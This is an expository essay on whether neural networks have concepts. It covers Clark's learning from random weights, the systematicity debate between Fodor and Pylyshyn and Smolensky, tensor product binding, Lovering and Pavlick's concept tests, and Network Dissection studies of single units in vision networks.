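A network that starts with random weights has no such stock. Clark thinks those weights represent nothing, yet training can give the network an ability that also works on new cases. Fodor does not count it as learning if a bang on the head or a pill happens to give someone a knowledge of Latin. The network's training meets even his standards, because what the network acquires depends on the content of its examples.

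Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater suggested that such a network still tests hypotheses, with each setting of the weights as a hypothesis and the error as the test. Clark replies that the early hypotheses are not made of meaningful parts. He grants, however, that no system's *potential* to represent things can increase. For example, a network whose inputs carry no information about size will never learn to sort by size. His third feature therefore concerns how networks learn and does not remove the limits on what they can learn.

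Clark uses the random network to show that learning of this kind is possible, but he expects real brains to begin with a good deal of structure. Training may also need structure. Elman found that a network failed to learn a complicated grammar from simple and complex sentences mixed together, but succeeded when the simple ones came first, or when its memory was short at the start and grew during training. Clark saw a link with child development, which Green doubts because children hear simple and complex sentences together. Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a commentary on a talk by Clark, says he has heard of as many failures with gradual training as successes.

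### What do the learned states represent?

Stich agrees that random weights are not basic concepts, but complains that Clark never says what makes a later state a representation. If a pattern of hidden activity represents the letter A after training, when did it begin to do so? Does it represent A better as the network becomes more accurate? When does the network misrepresent A, rather than represent something else? Philosophers had written a great deal about such questions, but Stich found no reference to their work in Clark's book.

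In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark gives a partial answer, though not in reply to Stich. He adopts Paul and Patricia Churchland's notion of calibrational content, on which a state represents whatever it repeatedly and reliably indicates. In this sense, a certain height of the column in a thermometer represents 0 °C. Representation can then come in degrees, because a state can become more reliable during training. Mistakes are harder to account for. If a unit responds to dogs and also, quite reliably, to foxes, one can say that it represents dogs and misrepresents foxes as dogs, or that it represents dogs-or-foxes and makes no mistake. We can't tell which description is right from the unit's reliability alone.

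Clark also thinks that some states may represent nothing outside the system. His example is Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi's simulation of creatures that search for food on a grid. Each creature had two small networks, a teacher that supplied target movements and a student that learned from them during the creature's life. The first generation had 100 creatures, and all their weights were random. After 5,000 moves, the 20 that had eaten most each left five offspring with slightly altered copies of their original weights.

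After about 200 generations the creatures ate very successfully once they had learned, but newborn students did very badly. When the teachers controlled movement directly, they did worse than trained students. When Nolfi and Parisi replaced an evolved student's starting weights with random ones, it never learned to eat well, so the evolved weights contained something useful. Clark interprets this to mean that those weights put the student in a good position to learn from that particular teacher. No everyday word describes such knowledge, and a researcher who looked for units for food or distance would miss it.

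### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, is one of Clark's main examples of learning from random weights. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, examined a version with 80 hidden units. It read seven letters at a time and chose a phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle one. Each letter had its own input unit and each phoneme had its own output unit, so only the hidden layer could develop a distributed code. After training on 16,000 words, the network chose the right phoneme 90% of the time when tested on 1,000 new words.

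For each of 48 phonemes, Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations over all the contexts in which the network had produced that phoneme correctly. He calculated the correlation *r* between each pair of averages and used 1 − *r* as the distance between them. Cluster analysis then repeatedly merged the two closest groups until all the phonemes belonged to one tree.

The tree's main division was between vowels and consonants, with two exceptions. The vowels divided further by whether the tongue is at the front or back of the mouth, and then by its height. The consonants mostly grouped by spelling. For instance, the opening sounds of "test", "thin" and "shin" were in one group, and the letter T can help spell all three.

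The network had no information about tongues, but its apparent knowledge of phonetics may have come from English spelling. Rosenberg looked at the dictionary and found that English spells similar vowels in similar ways. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for example, each correspond to the letter O about half the time and to U about half the time. For ten vowels, these spelling frequencies predicted how far forward the tongue is about as well as the hidden units did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. They predicted tongue height less well, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.96 for the hidden units, perhaps because height depends on several letters at once. But high correlations are easy to get with so few vowels and three or four fitted factors, so even the network's advantage on height is uncertain.

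Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, raises the same problem for Elman's network. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had counted how often words occurred within two places of each other in a large collection of online discussions. They clustered the words by these counts, without using a network, and got grammatical and semantic groups much like Elman's. Thornton concludes that such analyses mainly reveal the statistics of the training data.

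The groups can be in both the data and the network, and a network that picks up a regularity has learned something. But a human-like grouping is weak evidence of human-like concepts if it was already in data that people produced. In Rosenberg's study of errors, NETtalk tended to confuse vowels with other vowels, especially ones with similar tongue positions. This suggests that the groups affected its output, but shared spellings could also have caused those mistakes.

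### What Clark wanted from cluster analysis

Thornton reports that in 1990 Clark called a fully interpreted cluster analysis the nearest connectionist counterpart to a classical competence theory. Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* describes a competence theory as one that sets out the abstract structure of a solution without specifying a particular procedure. A grammar is a typical example. Classical researchers start with the theory and look for a mechanism that could carry it out, whereas Clark recommends training a network first and then working up to a description of what it has learned.

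He warned against mistaking that description for the full explanation because, in Green's summary, it misses important facts about how the network changes over time. In Rosenberg's averages, a hidden unit that is fully on in half the contexts of a phoneme and off in the rest looks the same as one that is always at 0.5. The averages therefore hide the context sensitivity that Clark considers a central feature of these models. A cluster analysis of a trained network also can't show what would happen if training continued, and Clark made this the main point of his reply to a critic named Marinov.

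### The reply to Marinov

Marinov had questioned whether distributed networks differ in any deep way from symbolic programs that learn. One such program, ID3, builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about an item's features, using at each branch the question that best sorts the training examples. Like networks, ID3 learns from statistics, and its features can be as fine-grained as the programmer likes.

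In his reply, *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Clark concedes that fine-grained units, distributed codes and statistical learning are not enough to set connectionism apart. He says the real difference is that a network creates a whole system of distributed representations and stores them on top of one another. Two systems could sort the same items equally well and still differ in this way. The difference shows most clearly during learning, when a system learns several tasks at once or has to learn something new later.

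Suppose a decision tree and a neural network can both tell dogs from cats and must now learn to tell wolves from foxes. A programmer can build a second tree and leave the first unchanged. If the network uses the same hidden units for both tasks, it may learn the new one faster because some of its existing features are useful, but interference may make it worse at telling dogs from cats.

This makes Clark's claim testable, though the contrast is one of degree. If a tree ends in the same branch for several animals, editing that branch also changes its answer for all of them. Clark also had good reason not to base his case on performance at a single task. Stich cites comparisons by Brian McLaughlin and Ted Warfield in which symbolic programs recognised patterns about as accurately as networks of the time and learned much faster. Networks have since overtaken such programs at recognising photographs,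 but this doesn't by itself show that shared storage is the reason.

### Must a concept be a single thing inside?

Shared storage and context sensitivity create a problem for the view that a concept is an item in the head. If a system stores its knowledge of dogs in the same weights as everything else it knows, and that knowledge takes a different form in each context, perhaps nothing inside the system is its concept of a dog.

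The philosopher Martin Davies argued in 1991 that having a concept requires a common mechanism behind its many uses. Recognising a dog, expecting it to bark and understanding a remark about dogs would all have to involve that mechanism. Some networks seem to lack such a mechanism. If they proved to be the best models of human thought, it would follow that people do not have concepts.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, make a similar argument about beliefs. They hold that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, treats beliefs as separate inner states that have meanings and cause behaviour. In one example, a man named Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

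In another example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and also to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could have made her go. People assume that there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues see no separate states that could make such claims true in a network where every weight helps to store every item. They conclude that if networks of this type are the right account of human memory, beliefs do not exist, but they take no position on whether that account is right.

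Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap in this argument. A belief doesn't need its own part of the network to be a cause, because a pattern spread over many units can also have effects. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though the complicated chemical structure behind it may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

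The network with three stored statements supports her view of Henry's case. Subtracting the contribution of "fish have gills" changes the weights from ¼, ¾, −¼ and ¼ to 0, ½, 0 and ½. Every weight changes, but the network still answers correctly about dogs and cats and now gives 0 for fish, so it has lost exactly one item. Egan cites a simple distributed network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which a single representation can also be added or deleted.

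The example also covers something like Alice's case. When the network answers the question about dogs, the stored fact about fish adds ¼ through each of the first two units and subtracts ¼ through each of the others. Its total effect is zero, so it is inactive on that occasion. This works because the three codes are orthogonal and the output is a plain sum. With overlapping codes or thresholds, one fact's contribution to the result may have no clear value. The stored facts also can't be recovered from the weights alone, since other facts could add up to the same four numbers. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the separate beliefs exist only in the description of someone who knows how the network was built.

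### Concepts as sets of skills

Clark's argument differs from Egan's. He denies that everyday talk about concepts and beliefs describes separate parts of the mind. To say that someone has the concept of a dog is to credit them with a range of skills that may depend on several mechanisms with nothing obvious in common. The skills belong together because people have an interest in grouping them.

In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark imagines a complex device that knows about rocks and mines. It contains many small networks, each of which handles an odd fragment of the task, and none of them knows what a mine is. Clark thinks the device as a whole could still know. He points to patients with brain damage who lose one narrow ability, such as recognising faces, but keep others that seem closely related. These cases suggest that human knowledge is also divided in ways that ordinary language would not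 lead us to expect. He thinks such fragmentation probably comes with any behaviour rich enough to deserve the word "knows".

Beliefs then explain behaviour more loosely, without describing the mechanism behind it. A person who thinks a film starts at 11 p.m. when it starts at 10 will arrive late, whatever is going on inside their head. Green reports that Clark compares this to saying that a match lit because someone struck it. The explanation leaves out the chemistry of burning, but it is informative because the match would not have lit otherwise.

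Alice's case is difficult for this account. Suppose she went to the office because she wanted to see her assistant. Without that desire, she would have gone anyway to send her e-mail, so it is false that she would have stayed at home. Clark could consider finer details, such as whether she would have turned back if she had heard on the way that her assistant was ill. Such details could often identify the active desire without anyone inspecting her brain. If two people would behave identically in every such situation, Clark's account gives little basis for saying that different desires moved them.

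### Look-up tables and cats

A purely behavioural account of having a concept seems too permissive. A robot that looked up its responses in an enormous table, with an entry for every possible situation, might behave just like a person, but Clark doesn't want to say that it has beliefs. In *Associative Engines* he therefore also requires that anyone who has a concept be able to judge that they have misapplied it in the past, and that they sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it.

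Stich thinks these conditions exclude too much. He is fairly sure that his cat can't judge that it once misapplied a concept, so on Clark's account the cat has no concepts and no beliefs. Many people who live with cats would disagree, which matters because Clark presents the conditions as part of what ordinary people mean. Stich adds that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about ordinary people's views without collecting evidence, and that introspection is no better a guide to folk psychology than it is to people's intuitions about physics, which are often surprising.

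The condition about mistakes also does little to exclude the robot, because its table could include the response "I was wrong to call that a dog", given at the right moment. Only an inner difference would exclude it, either that it says this without judging it to be true or that it isn't conscious. A present-day language model can also withdraw an earlier label when asked to check it, so on Clark's conditions, whether it has concepts would depend largely on whether it really judges and whether it is conscious.

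*Dealing in Futures* contains a less demanding requirement, based on the common assumption that what someone does now draws on stored information about their past experiences. The robot fails this requirement because its table was complete before it had any experiences. A cat that avoids a dog because one chased it last week meets the requirement. Clark offers this as an example of how inner facts can matter, not as a replacement for his two conditions.

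### What finding a dog unit would show

If Clark is right, searching for a dog unit is a poor way to find out whether a system has the concept of a dog. A system with no such unit might still recognise dogs, draw sensible conclusions about them and notice its own mistakes, using different groups of units for each ability. On his view, it would have the concept if it also met his condition about consciousness.

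A network with a perfect dog unit might do nothing except label photographs. Clark discusses a real network about this complex, which Paul Churchland had described as telling mines from rocks. Clark considers it too limited to have real beliefs about mines, and he would say the same of a symbolic program that could only sort its inputs into those two groups. The form of the representation makes no difference, because both systems lack the other skills needed for such beliefs.

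Davies gives inner organisation more importance, but a dog unit would not settle the question for him either. The common mechanism could be a pattern over many units. A single unit would qualify only if recognising dogs, reasoning about them and understanding talk of them all depended on it. A unit that is active for every picture of a dog may contribute only to the label "dog".

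## The classical view that concepts are recombinable symbols

Davies required a single mechanism behind the many uses of a concept. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the more specific claim that a person's representation of a dog must be a part of each thought the person has about dogs, much as the word "dog" is a part of the sentence "the dog is asleep". According to this view, known in cognitive science as the classical view, people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine into larger symbols according to rules.

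Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with connectionists that there are mental representations and that the brain may be a network at the level of neurons. They also don't object to Smolensky's fine-grained features. They object that in a connectionist model one representation can only excite or inhibit another, whereas in a classical model it can also be part of another.

### Parts of a thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B", where A and B are any two statements. One is a neural network with a unit for "A and B" and another for A, and activity in the first excites the second. Swapping the labels on the units would not change how activity spreads. The other is a classical machine that writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. Because the expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, this one rule covers every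 case, however complicated P and Q are, while the network needs a separate connection for each.

A part of this kind is a constituent, which Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish from a feature. A network might represent a cup by a pattern that includes a unit for having a handle. That unit represents a property of the cup, but it isn't part of the symbol for a cup in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

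A connectionist could represent "John loves Mary" on its own with three features: John as subject, loving, and Mary as object. But features like these can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because both have the same six. More specific features, such as John as the one who loves Mary, would distinguish them, but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that a network would need about as many features as there are sentences.

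### Systematic thought

The traditional argument for constituents is that thought is productive. People can understand indefinitely many sentences, so they must build them from a limited stock of parts. Rumelhart and McClelland doubt the premise, because hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that such sentences overload memory, and that others with just as many embedded clauses are easy to follow, such as those about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they don't rest their case on an unlimited ability that nobody can observe.

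One argument for the classical view relies on systematicity: the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book, however, could easily know one sentence and not the other. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, we would expect people who can think one to be able to think the other.

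The same holds for inference. People who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a sentence that names four people, can also conclude it from one that names three. A network with a separate unit for each premise could fail on the sentence with three names, because nothing connects the units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. They were prepared to bet that any creature that can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. But Clark thought that people may acquire systematicity by learning a language. Animals that pass such tests without language would count against his explanation.

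Parts must also keep roughly the same meaning in different combinations. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Smolensky had said that the patterns for coffee in different contexts share only a family resemblance, and Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nobody has explained what kind of resemblance would keep such inferences valid.

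This leads to a dilemma. If a network has no constituents, its systematicity is an accident. Its designer could add a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl", but would still have to explain why natural minds that can represent one can always represent the other. If the network does have constituents, and its processes depend on them, then it implements a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn are happy with that outcome, because networks would then explain how the brain runs a symbol system rather than replace the symbols.

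By this standard, sorting photographs is very weak evidence that a network has concepts like people's. A network could label every dog correctly without having a representation of a dog that can be part of both "the dog is behind the sofa" and "the sofa is behind the dog". A unit that responds only to dogs would not be enough to provide one. The network in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example has one unit per meaning, and they think their argument applies equally if a pattern over many units replaces each one.

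### Binding fillers to roles

Smolensky thought that this last step was wrong and that patterns over many units could have constituents. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a general way to build them. A structure has roles, such as the one who chases and the one being chased, and each role has a filler, such as a dog or a cat. Every filler and every role has its own activation vector. To bind filler **f** to role **r**, the network uses one unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit, with the activation

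b_ij = f_i r_j

The full set of these products is the tensor product **f** ⊗ **r**. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of its bindings.

Let the filler vectors be (1, 2) for the dog and (3, 1) for the cat, and let the role vectors be (1, 1) for the chaser and (1, −1) for the chased. Two filler units and two role units require four binding units, one for each pair of filler and role units.

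| Binding unit | Dog as chaser | Cat as chased | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler 1 × role 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Filler 1 × role 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| Filler 2 × role 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Filler 2 × role 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Simply adding the dog and cat vectors would give (4, 3) whichever animal did the chasing. Here the same four units represent both events, but the values of the second and fourth change sign when the animals swap roles.

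To find out who is chasing, we multiply each binding unit by the matching number in the chaser's pattern and add the results for each filler unit. The first filler unit gets 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the second gets 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing both by 1² + 1² = 2 gives (1, 2), which is the dog's pattern. The cat's pattern contributes nothing because the two role patterns are orthogonal, meaning the products of their matching numbers add up to zero.

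With other role patterns, the result can include part of the cat's pattern. If the chaser were (1, 0) and the chased (0.6, 0.8), the same procedure would return the dog's pattern plus 0.6 times the cat's, or (2.8, 2.6). Smolensky proves that exact recovery is possible as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Here, multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead of the chaser's own pattern cancels the cat and returns (1, 2). But two role units can support at most two independent patterns, so with a third role, the recovered fillers would start to mix.

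If each role has a single unit of its own, the scheme reduces to a separate group of units for each role, which is one of the remedies Hinton and colleagues suggested for the binding problem. NETtalk's input layer had this form. Smolensky showed that roles can also be distributed, so that every unit may help to represent every part.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of the two couples returns if two events occur at once. When a dog chases a cat and a man chases a horse, the sum of the four bindings is the same as when the dog chases the horse and the man chases the cat. Smolensky addresses this by making roles more specific, such as the chaser of a cat, and building those roles from smaller parts with another tensor product. The network doesn't need a new primitive feature for every sentence, but it needs more units. With ten units each for the filler, the type of role and the other animal, a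 three-way product takes 1,000 units.

### Can a part that isn't there be a cause?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that this does not escape the dilemma. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition, by which one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. The word "dog" meets this condition in any sentence that contains it. In the table, the pattern for the dog as chaser is 1, 1, 2, 2, but when the dog chases the cat the units are at 4, −2, 3, 1, and the first pattern does not occur anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that no process in the network can respond to that pattern, because a pattern that does not occur can't cause anything.

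The example gives them some support, because the pattern 4, −2, 3, 1 is also what the network would produce if fillers (4, 3) and (−2, 1) occupied roles (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can't tell from the four activations which description is right.

The rest of the network can show whether the dog pattern has a causal role, though. Suppose a further unit receives the first two binding units, each through a weight of ½. When the dog chases the cat, its activation is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1, the first number in the dog's pattern. The activation is still 1 if any other animal replaces the cat, but it becomes 5 if an animal whose pattern is (5, 0) replaces the dog. The unit's activation therefore depends on who is chasing and not on who is being chased, even though the unit receives no separate dog pattern. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that only the four activations are causes. But Egan's comparison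 with genes applies here too, since a cause can have a distinct role in one theory without being a distinct object in a lower-level one.

Aydede thinks both sides have misunderstood what is at stake. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a language of thought by two conditions: representations have a structure of parts that fixes their meaning, and processes are sensitive to that structure. They did not require the parts to sit side by side like words on a page. If tensor products meet the two conditions, Aydede argues, then Smolensky's networks are a new and possibly exciting kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one. This reading of the definition is convincing. It also makes the label "language of thought" less important to the question of whether a network's concepts resemble a person's, because the resemblance would lie in how the parts recombine.

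Smolensky rejected using networks merely to implement a symbolic system, which he expected to be just as brittle as the symbolic program. He wanted the representations to have symbolic structure and the processing to be connectionist, with many small constraints operating in parallel rather than rules applied one after another. Whether this approach is a rival to the classical view depends on whether the network can use the structure without first turning it back into separate symbols.

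### From active to passive in one step

*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) reports an experiment on that question. Chalmers first had a network compress sentences into patterns over 13 units. He used Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, which trains a network to compress three patterns of 13 numbers into one and then reconstruct all three. The compressed pattern can be one of the three inputs at the next step, so a phrase can become part of a longer sentence. The sentences were 125 active ones, such as "John loves Michael", and the 125 matching passives, such as "Michael is loved by John".

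A second network then trained on 75 pairs to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence directly into the one for its passive. Chalmers tested it on the other 50 active sentences, and every output decoded to the correct passive. Accuracy was also 100% on the reverse task, turning passives into actives. The second network did not extract "John" or "Michael" and move them to new positions, as a classical program would. Chalmers concludes that a network can use the structure of a sentence without implementing a classical procedure.

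The 50 sentences were new to the second network but not to the first, which had learned to compress all 250. Each position had only five possible words, so each word appeared in a given position in an average of 15 of the 75 training sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the network can handle new combinations of familiar words in familiar positions. It doesn't show that a network trained on "John" only as a subject could handle the word as an object, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn say people can do. Chalmers didn't offer the network as a model of learning, and he admits that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences.

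Chalmers also finds a flaw in the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that networks with one unit per concept lack constituents, then extend this to all distributed networks in a few sentences. But everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, and such a network does have constituents. The argument makes no exception for it, so the extension must be faulty. Some readers avoid this problem by taking Fodor and Pylyshyn to be arguing about every system without classical constituents. Chalmers replies that this version assumes what it should prove, that only classical constituents can make concepts recombinable.

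### Possible or necessary?

Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection applies whether or not the parts are present. They grant that Smolensky could wire a network that represents "the girl loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves the girl". But he could just as easily wire one that links "John loves the girl" to some unrelated thought. Since all human minds are systematic, Fodor and McLaughlin want a theory on which minds have to be systematic. Present-day language models handle both sentences, but this would not satisfy them, because it shows only that systematic networks are possible, which they already grant.

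Chalmers answers that the unsystematic networks are the wrong models. A brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. In his view, connectionists must identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain why normal development always produces networks with that property. He thinks they had done only the first.

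The classical view also has trouble meeting the demand for necessity. A grammar made of symbols and rules can allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object, so that it produces "John loves the girl" but never "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage in which they treat subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase, but nothing in the idea of a symbol system guarantees this. Both sides therefore need to explain why people end up with a systematic grammar.

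The two sides never reached agreement. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, replied to a further paper by Smolensky. Smolensky had claimed that vectors encoding classical trees solved the problem of systematicity in principle, but Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that this solution still fails. Other critics denied that thought is systematic at all, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, tried to rebut them.

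### Fodor's criteria as tests for image networks

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned part of this dispute into experiments on vision. They devised tests for four of the five conditions on concepts that Fodor set out in 1998. They left out the fifth, that people learn many of their concepts, because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

| Fodor's condition | Test |
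|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things in the world, and different people share them | The network labels images by the features that define each class |
| Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of one another | One detector finds the same part in combinations it was not trained on |
| The same condition | Removing one part leaves the others intact |
| Concepts are mental causes and effects | Removing a part changes the label accordingly |

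The images showed simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy). A dax was horizontal, oval and clean. Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks. One had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two came from CLIP, a system trained on images with captions. The other two started from random weights and learned only the 18 classes.

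All five networks got about 98% of labels right on the first test. Lovering and Pavlick then made the test harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of the training images, so that a network could get almost everything right by colour alone. On new images where colour did not indicate the class, the three pretrained networks still scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing, and the other two scored lower than the pretrained ones.

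For the second test, Lovering and Pavlick trained a simple detector on the networks' activation vectors, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. For example, it might learn to tell the three layouts apart using only clean ovals, then be tested on rectangles. Accuracy on unseen combinations was around 75%, compared with 33% for guessing layout or shape and 50% for guessing outline. Accuracy rose when the detector was trained on more combinations. The activity that marks a vertical layout is therefore much the same whatever the shape, as we would expect if layout were a constituent.

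The third test removed a part. Lovering and Pavlick found the direction that best separated, say, the layouts, and set every activation vector to zero along it. The layout detector's accuracy then mostly fell to chance, while the detectors for shape and outline kept working. Removing one part did some damage to the others when the method had only a few combinations to learn from, but overall the networks passed.

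All five failed the last test. With layout removed, a network should confuse classes that differ only in layout, but it still told them apart far more often than chance. Removing further directions made it worse at everything, including shape and outline. So the labels did not depend on the parts that the detectors found.

A network with two copies of the same information would behave like this. Suppose two units are both positive for ovals and negative for rectangles, and the detector uses the first while the labels depend on the second. Switching off the first unit disables the detector but leaves the labels unchanged. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network might instead have a separate representation of each whole combination and use that to label the image. They also warn that their removal method may be at fault, since it can only remove information that lies along a straight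 line in the activation space.

Lovering and Pavlick looked for the missing connection in earlier layers. Classes became recognisable only after their parts did, which fits the idea that the network builds classes from parts. But if a detector mistook an oval for a rectangle in an image, the label at that layer usually didn't contain the matching mistake. The final layer was the only one where the two sets of errors agreed closely in most of the networks. They consider this inconclusive, because if a layer doesn't yet distinguish ovals from rectangles, the detector's output and the label may be separate guesses.

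The pretrained networks date from 2021 or earlier, so these scores are not a guide to current vision models. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge a more lasting limitation, which is that the tests use concepts whose features can be combined in any order. A dax is horizontal, oval and clean, so a network can represent it by adding up three patterns. Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense concerns cases where the arrangement matters, such as a square that is larger than a triangle. A network that only added up features could pass all four tests and still have the binding problem.

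A network represented an elephant and a pink ball together as roughly the sum of its patterns for each. If its pattern for a pink ball were also just the sum of its patterns for pink and ball, a pink elephant beside a plain ball would produce the same total. To show that a network distinguishes the two scenes, an experimenter would have to swap the colours and change nothing else in the picture.

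## The claim that single units in vision networks stand for human concepts

Smolensky's main reason for expecting subconceptual units would no longer be convincing if training regularly produced units with the meanings of ordinary words. In the 2010s, researchers studying networks trained on photographs began to report such units. A network that had learned to classify places had a unit for table lamps, and one that had learned to classify objects had a unit for bicycle wheels, though nobody had designed either unit.

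A few good examples can't establish that single units in vision networks represent individual human concepts, because anyone who looks at thousands of units will find some that seem to match a word. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a way to score every unit in a network against a fixed list of concepts.

### Matching units to labelled regions

The list comes from Broden, a set of pictures that Bau and colleagues assembled from several existing collections. In most of the pictures, labels show which pixels belong to which objects, parts and materials. Labels for textures and scenes cover whole pictures, and a program added the names of colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The set covers 1,197 concepts.

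A unit in an image network runs at every position in a picture, so it produces a grid of activations rather than one number. Bau and colleagues ran the pictures through the network and found, for each unit, the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Above this threshold, the unit counts as "on". They enlarged each grid to the size of its picture and compared the region where the unit was on with the region labelled, say, "dog". The score is called intersection over union:

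IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the region where the unit is on, and L is the labelled region. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions and the denominator is the number in at least one, both summed over the pictures.

Suppose the pictures have 100,000 pixels in total. The unit is on at 500 of them, dogs cover 800, and 300 are in both groups. The union is 500 + 800 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the score is 300/1,000 = 0.3. The highest score a unit that is on at 500 pixels could get here is 500/800, or about 0.63, if all 500 fell on dogs.

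Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and they labelled it with the best-matching concept. In the example, an overlap of 51 pixels would be enough. That is far more than the 4 pixels expected by chance, but about nine-tenths of the region where the unit is on would lie outside any dog. Critics have called this cut-off too generous. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

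### How many units matched

The counts that most favour the claim come from human judgements rather than the overlap score. In an earlier study of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, people described what the photograph patches that most strongly activated each unit had in common, and other people judged whether the descriptions were right. In a version trained to classify 205 kinds of place, the judges accepted the descriptions of 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted these units by type in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Of the 57 in the first layer, 36 were colour units and only 2 were object units, while 114 of the 194 in the last layer were object units.

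The automatic labels were less accurate than the descriptions people had written. For the last layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

But people saw only the patches that activated a unit most, which can mislead them. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit that people labelled "sofa" from its top twenty images. The overlap method labelled it "ceiling", because the unit was often active on ceilings in a sample of a thousand images. The human counts are therefore good evidence about what activates a unit most, but weaker evidence about what else activates it.

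Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors in three deeper networks than in AlexNet, and more in networks trained on places than in those trained on objects. They suggest that recognising the objects in a place helps a network recognise the place. The AlexNet result also held across training runs, since copies that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors.

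In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later studied VGG-16, a network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. They used a second network to label image regions, and counted a unit as active at the 1% of positions where it responded most strongly. Together, the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Often, several units matched the same concept.

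One of the 512 units, unit 150, responded to airplanes. The training labels included "airfield", "runway" and "hangar", but not "airplane", and pictures of such places don't always show one. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, which had not been used to train the network. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The unit's overlap score was only 0.09, so a unit with a low score can still be a useful detector. The threshold still made many errors, so the unit is a fairly good indicator of airplanes but not a complete concept of one.

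A person who had to explain why a picture shows an airfield would probably mention the airplanes. It is therefore a weak defense of Smolensky to say that the task was to name scenes and that "airplane" is only an ingredient of "airfield".

### Rotating the axes

The matches might not have been specific to single units. An earlier study by other researchers had concluded that single units were no easier to interpret than random weighted combinations of units. If most directions in the activation space match some concept, units will too, because each unit is a direction in that space.

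Bau and colleagues tested this with the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They rotated its 256 axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation keeps all distances and angles, and the next layer can undo it. If *Q* is the rotation, **r** = *Q***x** is the rotated activation vector, and *g* is the rest of the network, then

g(*Q*ᵀ**r**) = g(**x**)

A network that first applies *Q*ᵀ, which reverses the rotation *Q*, classifies every picture exactly as before. But after the rotation by *Q*, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

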